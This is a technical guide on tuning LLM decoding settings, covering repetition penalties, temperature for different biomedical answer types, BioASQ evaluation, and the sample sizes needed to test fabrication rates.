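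With this penalty, both models ran at temperature 0 with practically no loops and no loss of accuracy. It slowed a 32-billion-parameter model by only 0.03%. The tests covered two models and two kinds of exam question. Developers can use the method only if their serving software offers it.

The LZ penalty still favours new words over ones the answer has already used. By the paper's formula, a name last used 100 tokens ago loses about 1.5 points relative to an unused name, which cuts its odds to about a fifth. Unlike a frequency penalty, the LZ penalty is no larger after the tenth use than after the first. But you could not tell from exam scores whether an explanation had switched to the wrong name halfway through.

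### What Qwen recommends

The Qwen team suggests a presence penalty between 0 and 2 to reduce repetition, but warns that high values can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. The mixing may happen because, once an answer has used an English word, the penalty lowers that word's score by up to 2 points but not the score of its Chinese equivalent.

The recommended presence penalty depends on the model version. Qwen recommends 1.5 for compressed copies of Qwen3-8B, which store their parameters at lower precision. For Qwen3.6 in thinking mode on general tasks, it recommends a presence penalty of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1, which switches both off. One list on a Qwen3.6 model page gives a presence penalty of 1.5 when thinking is off, but PhilippeEiffel points out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* that the page's two lists disagree. Anyone who copies settings from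 a model page should test them.

Penalties on single tokens can also fail to stop loops in which the model repeats an action in different words. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a forum thread, a user describes a model that finished a large file, rejected it and started again, several times. A repetition penalty of 1.1 at a temperature of 0.4 seemed to help until the text reached about 30,000 tokens. One user's account is weak evidence, but the behaviour resembles a trace from Pipis and colleagues in which a model repeatedly made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and restarted.

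### Names, numbers and punctuation that have to recur

By the same arithmetic, a frequency penalty can harm a correct answer. An explanation of the drug warfarin needs to name it many times. If the name is a single token and the answer has used it four times, a penalty of 0.5 subtracts 2 from the name's logit. At a temperature of 1, that cuts its odds to about 14% of what they were, so a name with a probability of 90% falls to 55%. Some replacements, such as "the drug", would be harmless, but another drug's name could be dangerous. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doesn't protect the name much. The same penalty then reduces its probability from 99% to 60%.

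Longer names usually consist of several tokens, and the penalty lowers the score of each one. After the name has appeared ten times, the probability of a middle token falls from 99.9% to 87%. In the other 13% of cases, the model starts the name correctly but finishes it wrongly.

Numbers are at greater risk because different numbers share the same digits. If a model treats each digit as a token, a list of doses such as 100, 250 and 400 mg soon contains a dozen zeros. A frequency penalty of 0.5 then subtracts 6 from the logit for zero, so a zero that had a 99.9% probability now has 71%, even though no dose has appeared twice.

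A ten-field JSON object whose values are all text contains 40 quotation marks. If the model writes each one as the same token, and that token leads the next most likely one by 10 points, a frequency penalty of 0.5 removes the lead after 20 uses, halfway through the object. An output schema prevents the resulting punctuation errors, but a list can still end early because the schema allows either a comma or a closing bracket after each item. A comma that leads the bracket by 6 points loses its lead after 12 uses, so a list of 30 side effects may end at the thirteenth, and the object will pass every format check with the other 17 missing.

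A frequency penalty can even discourage a model from abstaining. If the model answers ten questions about a document in one response, and "Not in the document" is the right answer to the first five, a penalty of 0.5 will have lowered the logit of that phrase's first word by 2.5 when the model reaches the sixth. This reduces a 90% probability of abstaining to 42%, and the model may invent an answer instead.

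The closest test of how penalties affect format comes from programming, which also depends on exact punctuation. *Optimizing Large Language Model Hyperparameters for Code Generation* (Arora, Sayeed and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 13 simple Python tasks at 1,134 combinations of settings, with frequency and presence penalties ranging from −2 to 2 (negative values reward repetition). The model wrote the most correct programs at a frequency penalty of 0, and programs that would not run became more common as the penalty moved away from 0 in either direction. Frequency penalties between −1 and 1.5 did little harm, and the presence penalty had no noticeable effect on the number of correct programs.

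That tolerance probably arose because the programs were short. In a function that doubles a number, for example, few tokens recur often enough for a penalty to build up. Donato, Mariani and colleagues (2025) set both penalties to 0 when they tested GPT-4o for *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs*, because code has to reuse its variable names.

### Quoting a supplied document

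A repetition penalty that also counts the prompt, as in vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, favours paraphrase over exact quotation. A penalty of 1.2 lowers a logit of 20 by 3.3. If each token of a 50-token quotation has a logit of 20 and a probability of 99.9% before the penalty, and the competing tokens have not appeared before, the chance of copying the whole passage correctly at *T* = 1 drops from 95% to 25%. Greedy decoding would still copy it correctly in this example, because each correct token keeps the highest logit.

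A frequency penalty would do more damage if it also counted words in the prompt. A drug name that appears ten times in the source would start the answer with its score lowered by 5 points and its odds at less than 1% of their normal value. Donato and colleagues write that OpenAI's frequency penalty does count the prompt, which contradicts OpenAI's description. On any other service, a developer can test whether the penalty counts the prompt by asking the model to copy a repetitive paragraph exactly, once with the penalty and once without.

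### How penalties change the length

A penalty on generated text never lowers the end-of-answer token's score, because the answer ends as soon as the model picks that token. The penalty does lower the scores of common words as the text grows, so the end token becomes more likely relative to them. If the end token scores 6 points below "The" at the start of a new sentence, a frequency penalty of 0.5 closes the gap once "The" has started 12 sentences. Long answers may therefore stop before they are complete.

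A penalty can also make an answer run too long. A model normally ends its answer after a full stop, and the penalty lowers the full stop's score with each sentence, so the last sentence may run on. If the software also counts tokens in the prompt, the penalty can make the model less likely to stop, because in many chat models the token that ends an answer also closes every earlier turn of the conversation. These effects follow from the formulas, but their size depends on the model and on how the software treats special tokens.

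### Whether penalties cause false statements

Little direct evidence links frequency penalties to hallucination in question answering. The most detailed human judgements come from *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), and concern news writing by GPT-3, which is now a very old model. The model continued the first sentence of a news article for 80 to 145 tokens. Ten people marked the problems in each paragraph using Scarecrow, a scheme with ten categories, including repetition, irrelevance and factual errors.

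Greedy decoding without a penalty produced the worst text of all the GPT-3 settings, worse than that of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Adding a frequency penalty of 1 made it the best setting, with about as much text marked as wrong as in real news articles. The penalty reduced the share of text marked as wrong at every temperature and top-p the researchers tried. Even so, the model had not really caught up with human writers. When the researchers checked a sample of the marks, they estimated that 48% of those on the best GPT-3 text were real errors, compared with 9% of those on the human articles.

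Dou and colleagues break down the effect of randomness by type of error. Without a frequency penalty, a higher temperature or top-p made GPT-3 stray from the topic more often and repeat itself less. They report the penalty's effect only on total errors. Less repetition could therefore explain the whole improvement in the total, even if false statements became more common.

The totals also leave out claims that readers would have had to look up, which would usually include invented names and dates. The paper's raw counts include those claims and are less favourable to the penalty. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.96, readers made an average of 3.0 marks per paragraph without the penalty and 3.5 with it. With greedy decoding, the average fell from 3.3 to 2.7 with the penalty. The rise at *T* = 1 could mean more doubtful claims, or errors that were shorter but more numerous.

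To settle the matter, researchers would need factual questions whose answers must repeat a name or number, along with some questions that have no answer. They would have to vary each penalty separately, at temperatures of 0 and 1, in short and long answers, and with and without counting the prompt's tokens toward the penalty. They should score wrong names, wrong numbers, fabrications and abstentions separately from repetition, because a single quality score could hide an improvement in one and a decline in another. If 5% of answers are wrong without a penalty, they would need about 2,200 answers per setting for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%, though asking the same questions at every setting could reduce that number.

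### Stopping the run

A stopping rule avoids this trade-off because it doesn't change the logits, so answers that don't trigger it stay the same. Software checks the text as the model generates it and stops the run when it detects a loop. The definition from Pipis and colleagues could serve as the trigger. A repeating 30-token sentence would trigger the rule after about 600 tokens, far below the 32,768 that Qwen recommends as the output length for most queries.

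The system can then run the question again at a higher temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Roig found loop rates of 14% at temperature 0 and 2% at *T* = 1. If the two runs were independent, only 0.3% of questions would loop both times. The real figure would be higher, because a question that causes one loop is more likely to cause another.

For reasoning models, a developer can instead limit the number of tokens used for thinking, which Qwen calls a thinking budget. When the model reaches the limit, the software adds a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that time is limited and it must give the solution now, and the model continues from there. Qwen advises a budget of more than 1,024 tokens.

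*Beyond Sharpening* suggests that forcing a model to answer when it reaches the length limit can recover much of the lost accuracy. Extra training appeared to raise the distilled DeepSeek model's score by 1.0 to 5.5 points. When the original and the further-trained model both had to answer at the limit, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points, so much of the apparent gain had come from finishing before the limit.

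A thinking budget works only if the software enforces it. In *Qwen 3.8 get stuck in massive 20k–50k token thinking loops on SGLang?*, a user reports setting a budget of 2,048 tokens and then seeing the model think for more than 20,000. The serving software may not have supported the setting. According to the documentation for the earlier Qwen3, open-source serving programs did not support it, and developers had to build it themselves by generating the answer in two stages.

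## Choosing and testing settings for each answer type

A medical researcher may ask a system for a yes or no (does this treatment work?), a short fact (which disease does this drug treat?), a list (which drugs does this product contain?) or an explanation (what is this condition?). These types of answer go wrong in different ways, so a developer should test each one separately. There is very little evidence on whether each type also needs its own temperature.

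### A procedure

1. Start with the values that the model's maker recommends, and check that the API applies them.
2. For each answer type, pick the error that would do the most harm and decide how large an improvement would be worth having.
3. Settle the prompt, the source documents and any output schema before changing a decoding setting.
4. Change one setting at a time and use the same questions throughout. Try temperature first, top-p only if stray words appear, and a penalty only if the model loops.
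5. Run each question several times at each setting (five is a reasonable number) and average the results for that question.
6. Compare the winner with the starting values on new questions.
7. Give an answer type its own settings only if they clearly beat the shared ones.

The model maker's recommended values are the first to try because they can change from one model to the next, as DeepSeek's did between R1 and V4 Pro. Together AI warns that reasoning models perform noticeably worse when developers override the recommended values, but it gives no test results.

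It helps to choose the prompt before the settings because the prompt usually matters more. For this reason, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) gave 30 models the same prompts in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), an early large comparison. They note that details of the prompt can change one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%.

*LLMs in Qualitative Research* (Salgado, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) advises adjusting temperature and top-p independently because they interact. In the four-city example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 and top-p from 1 to 0.9 raises Canberra's probability from 64% to 88%. Changing only the temperature raises it to 86%, and changing only top-p raises it to 67%. A developer who changed both at once might credit top-p with an improvement that came almost entirely from temperature.

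### The error that matters most

BioASQ, a yearly contest in biomedical question answering, measures errors differently for different answer types. For yes/no questions, it averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". If the right answer is "yes" to 90 of 100 questions, a system that always says "yes" has an accuracy of 90% but an average F1 of 0.47. A developer whose users would be harmed mainly by a wrong "yes" should count those errors separately.

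For short facts, which BioASQ calls factoid questions, a system may return up to five names in order of confidence. The score is the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

$r_i$ is the position of the first correct name, so a correct name in first place scores 1 and one in second place scores 0.5. A question with no correct name scores 0, whether the system abstained or invented an answer. This makes the measure a poor guide for developers who want to reduce fabrication. It also overrates systems that show users only one answer.

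BioASQ scores lists by combining precision, which falls when a system adds wrong items, and recall, which falls when it leaves out right ones. For a list of possible drug interactions, recall should probably count for more, because a reader can check an extra item but may never notice a missing one.

Explanations are the hardest to score automatically. BioASQ scores them with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, and with human ratings of readability, recall, precision and repetition. According to BioASQ's results page, *Task 14b*, a good ROUGE score doesn't always mean a good human score. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges rated one of the team's 2025 systems poorly despite its high ROUGE score, and that the reverse also happened. A developer who chose a temperature by ROUGE alone could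 easily pick the wrong one.

### Starting points

The table gives a first value to try for each answer type. "Tests" means experiments compared the value with others, "vendor advice" means a company recommends it, and "custom" means people use it but haven't shown that it works better.

| Use | Starting point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any type, if the maker recommends values | The maker's values | Vendor advice |
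| Yes/no or multiple choice | *T* = 0 | Tests |
| Short fact | *T* = 0 | Tests of accuracy (tests of fabrication disagree) |
| List | *T* = 0, with an output schema | Vendor advice |
| Summary of a supplied document | *T* = 0.1 | Tests, on one old model |
| Explanation from the model's own knowledge | *T* = 0.7, top-p = 0.9 | Vendor advice |
| Several answers to combine into one | *T* = 0.9 | Custom (tests support combining, not this value) |
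| Rewording a question for a search | *T* = 0.2 | Custom |
| Frequency and presence penalties, any type | 0 | Tests, on short programs |

The first row overrides the others. For example, if a small reasoning model comes with a warning against greedy decoding, a temperature of 0 is a bad starting point even for a yes/no answer.

The values for lists and explanations come from Together AI, which recommends a temperature of 0 for extraction, classification and structured output, and 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9 for general chat. Explanations resemble chat in form, but in tests by Song and colleagues, greedy decoding beat sampling at *T* = 1 on requests for information, so explanations should be tested at both 0 and 0.7. For long documents that cause loops, Roig's compromise of 0.4 or 0.7 has better support.

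*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how original a research paper is, follows common practice in using temperatures of 0 to 0.1 to extract information and 0.2 to reword search queries. The reasoning is plausible, since extraction should be deterministic and rewording needs some variety. But a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 is so small that a developer would need a very large test to show that it matters.

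### What BioASQ entrants tested

BioASQ scores each answer type separately, so it would be well suited to testing whether the types need different settings. Its entrants treat the types differently, but the differences they describe are mostly in the prompts, the choice of models and how they combine answers.

In the 2025 contest, Chih, Han and colleagues tuned the temperature of their systems, which used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash (*NCU-IISR*). They found that a temperature of 0 generally gave more deterministic and concise answers, while slight increases sometimes made them more fluent or less rigid. They don't report the temperatures they tried or the scores for each, so readers can't tell whether the best temperature differed between yes/no answers and lists.

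Other teams ran more informative tests of their prompts. In *Prompting Matters*, Kim, Lee and colleagues compared ways of showing GPT-4o mini the relevant snippets, which are short passages from research papers. On questions from the 2024 contest, showing one snippet at a time instead of all together raised the factoid score from 0.65 to 0.74 but lowered the list score from 0.61 to 0.52. A single snippet often contains a complete short fact, but the items of a list may be spread over several snippets.

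In *Are Smaller Open-Weight LLMs Closing the Gap to Proprietary Models*, Stachura, Konieczna and Nowak (2025) found that solved examples in the prompt improved answers to factoid and list questions but made yes/no answers and summaries worse. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence of LLMs for Robust Biomedical QA*, Panou, Dimopoulos and colleagues (2025) tried all 8,191 combinations of 13 models. Combining six models worked best for factoid questions, but three worked best for lists because each additional model adds more wrong items. Neither paper's main text gives a temperature.

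Roh, Lee and colleagues built a separate process for each answer type in *From Voting to Agent Collaboration* (2026), again without reporting a temperature or top-p. For yes/no questions, they asked four models four times each, shuffled the snippets every time and took a majority vote. If any answer differed, they used further model calls to sort the evidence for and against before deciding. Shuffling the input is useful for getting varied answers from commercial models that don't let developers change the temperature.

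Even a team that tested temperature on BioASQ questions would have struggled to measure its effect, because the tests are small. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 teams entered the question-answering task, but the test had only 280 questions: 65 yes/no, 71 factoid, 71 list and 73 summary. *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (2025) reports about 340 for the 2025 test. If a system gets about 90% of yes/no answers right, a comparison between two separate sets of 65 questions has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

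Roh and colleagues chose their methods on even fewer questions. All 16 methods they compared for yes/no questions scored either 94.12% or 100%, which fits 16 or 17 correct answers out of 17, so the best methods got only one more question right than the rest.

### One setting or several

No study seems to have compared one setting for all four answer formats with a separate setting for each. The closest evidence comes from Orly and colleagues, who studied systems that make several attempts at a question. They calculated the best possible mix of temperatures across the attempts and compared it with a single temperature for all of them.

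Splitting the attempts at each question across a mix of temperatures beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers chose the single temperature to suit the number of attempts. A mix leaves fewer attempts at the temperature that works best for a given question, so it helps only when questions need very different temperatures. Most questions of similar difficulty had overlapping ranges of good temperatures.

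These results cover programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with a question counted as solved if any attempt is right. They can't show whether a list and an explanation need different temperatures, but they suggest that varying the temperature improves little on a well-chosen shared one. This agrees with the one-point average gain that Li and colleagues saw in an 8-billion-parameter model when they chose a temperature for each question.

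Orly and colleagues also found that a good temperature usually remains good when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. They distorted the mix at random, chose temperatures on the distorted version and tested them on the original. Even with severe distortion, about 90% of the choices reduced performance by less than 10%. A developer's test questions therefore don't have to match the difficulty of real users' questions exactly. However, the best temperature depended on the number of attempts, so a developer who switches from a single answer to a vote among 21 should test the temperature again.

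Using a temperature of 0 for the exact answer and 0.7 for the explanation can also require a second request, because each request normally has one temperature. Most of the systems that Chih and colleagues built return both parts together in one JSON object, so they would have to call the model twice. Chih and colleagues tried writing the explanation first and extracting the exact answer from it in a second step, but concluded that one step was often good enough and more efficient.

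### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a system invents an answer to 25% of the questions that its documents can't answer, and a developer hopes that a new temperature will lower this to 22%. If the two settings get separate random sets of questions, the number needed for each is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a test of two equally good settings will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With $p_1$ = 0.25 and $p_2$ = 0.22,

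$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.1875+0.1716)}{0.0009}\approx 3{,}100$$

The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

| Fabrication rate falls from 25% to | Questions needed per setting |
|---|---|
| 15% | 250 |
| 20% | 1,100 |
| 22% | 3,100 |
| 24% | 29,000 |

With only 500 questions per setting, the test would detect a fall from 25% to 22% about 20% of the time. The margin of error on the difference would be about five points.

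A comparison that uses the same questions for both settings needs far fewer of them, because only the questions whose verdict changes affect the result. If the new temperature stops a fabrication on 6.5% of questions and causes a new one on 3.5%, the net improvement is still three points, but about 870 questions are enough. If it stops fabrications on 4% and causes them on 1%, about 430 are enough. A pilot with 100 or 200 questions can roughly estimate how often the verdict changes. The developer then needs a paired test, such as McNemar's, which compares the number of changes in each direction.

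All these questions must be unanswerable from the documents. If a developer draws questions from real users and only one in ten is unanswerable, the test needs ten times as many questions. It should also include answerable questions, to check whether the model declines to answer too often.

Trying many settings can also make the best one look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests five temperatures on 300 different questions each, and all five have a true fabrication rate of 25%. The lowest of the five measured rates will be about 22% on average, just by chance, and the developer would report an improvement that isn't real. Testing the chosen setting on new questions exposes this error. Panou and colleagues had a partial safeguard when they compared 8,191 combinations of models, because the same general patterns appeared in questions from two different years.

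### Why repeated runs do not replace more questions

A developer with 300 questions might run each one ten times and treat the 3,000 results as almost enough for the first test. But ten answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If *m* is the number of questions, *r* the number of runs and $\rho$ the correlation between two runs of one question, the results are worth only as much as

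$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mr}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

separate questions. Suppose two runs get the same verdict, fabricated or not, 92.5% of the time. With a fabrication rate of 25%, that is a correlation of 0.8. The 3,000 answers are then worth about 366 questions, and even an unlimited number of runs would be worth only 375. If greedy decoding gives identical answers every time, ten runs add nothing.

Orly and colleagues collected about 1,500 answers per question at each temperature, but their estimates of average performance still had substantial errors because the questions differed so much in difficulty and in sensitivity to temperature. The trends became clearer when they compared each method with a common baseline on the same questions.

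Repeated runs are also needed to measure consistency, and in a paired test above *T* = 0 they average out random changes in the verdict. The developer should average each question's results at each setting, then compare those averages across questions. Treating all 3,000 answers as independent would make the margin of error much too small.

### Warning signs

A strange result often has a cause other than the setting under test. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Applying DeepSeek to BioASQ Task 13B*, submitted five systems to the first batch of the 2025 contest. All five had an accuracy of 29% on yes/no questions and an F1 score of 0 for "yes". A system would get these scores if it answered "no" to all 17 questions and was right five times. The same DeepSeek model scored 88% to 94% in the next batch, so the most likely cause is software that recorded unreadable answers as "no". That fault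 would make the answers look perfectly consistent, and changing the temperature would not fix it.

The order of the options can also distort a test. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions out of random words, each with four options and an arbitrary "correct" one, so a model should score about 25%. But when the researchers put the correct option in the same position in the test questions and the solved examples, some models scored above 95% by copying the pattern. Replacing the letters with identical dashes and asking for the answer's full text removed much of this effect. On real questions, it also reduced the variation in accuracy between option orders to about a third of its previous size.

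| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives one answer to every question | Software turns unreadable output into a default answer | The model's raw text |
| Results at *T* = 0 and *T* = 1 look the same | The API ignores temperature, or the model is very confident | An open-ended prompt at both values |
| Answers vary at *T* = 0 | Rounding, or a change of host or model version | The host and the exact version |
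| Answers change when options or documents change places | The model favours certain positions | Results with the order shuffled |
| Lists stop after one or two items | The examples show single items, or a frequency penalty is on | The examples, then the penalty |
| Names or numbers change partway through an answer | A penalty is too strong | The same question with penalties at 0 |
| Answers ignore some of the documents | The text exceeds the model's maximum input | The number of tokens in the prompt |
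| Accuracy rises but the number of scored answers falls | The score leaves out unreadable answers | Accuracy with those answers counted as wrong |
| Fabrication and correct answers both fall | The model abstains too often | Abstentions on answerable questions |

Chih and colleagues saw a similar problem on factoid questions, where their models sometimes gave only one name when several were correct. Salgado and colleagues warn that a chat interface may silently drop part of a long input. Such interfaces also tend to hide the temperature, so it is better to test through an API.

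### What to record

Salgado and colleagues recommend keeping every output together with the prompt and settings that produced it. To let others repeat a test, a developer should record:

- the model's exact name and version, the company that ran it and the dates of the test
- the full prompt, including system instructions, solved examples and the documents in the order the model received them
- every decoding setting, including those left at their defaults, and the seed, reasoning effort, token limit and output schema
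- for a model on the developer's own machines, the hardware, the numerical precision and the version of the serving software
- the questions, the number of runs and the rule for scoring abstentions and unreadable answers
- the raw outputs, with the reason each one stopped
- all the settings tried, with their results and margins of error

The scores should also come from one fixed system. Roh and colleagues report the best value any of their submissions achieved on each measure, and say that these values don't describe a single system. In the last batch of 2026, their best list precision was 0.67 and their best recall was 0.71, but their best combined score was 0.57. Different submissions had the highest precision and the highest combined score, so a developer who copied either one would not get all three results.
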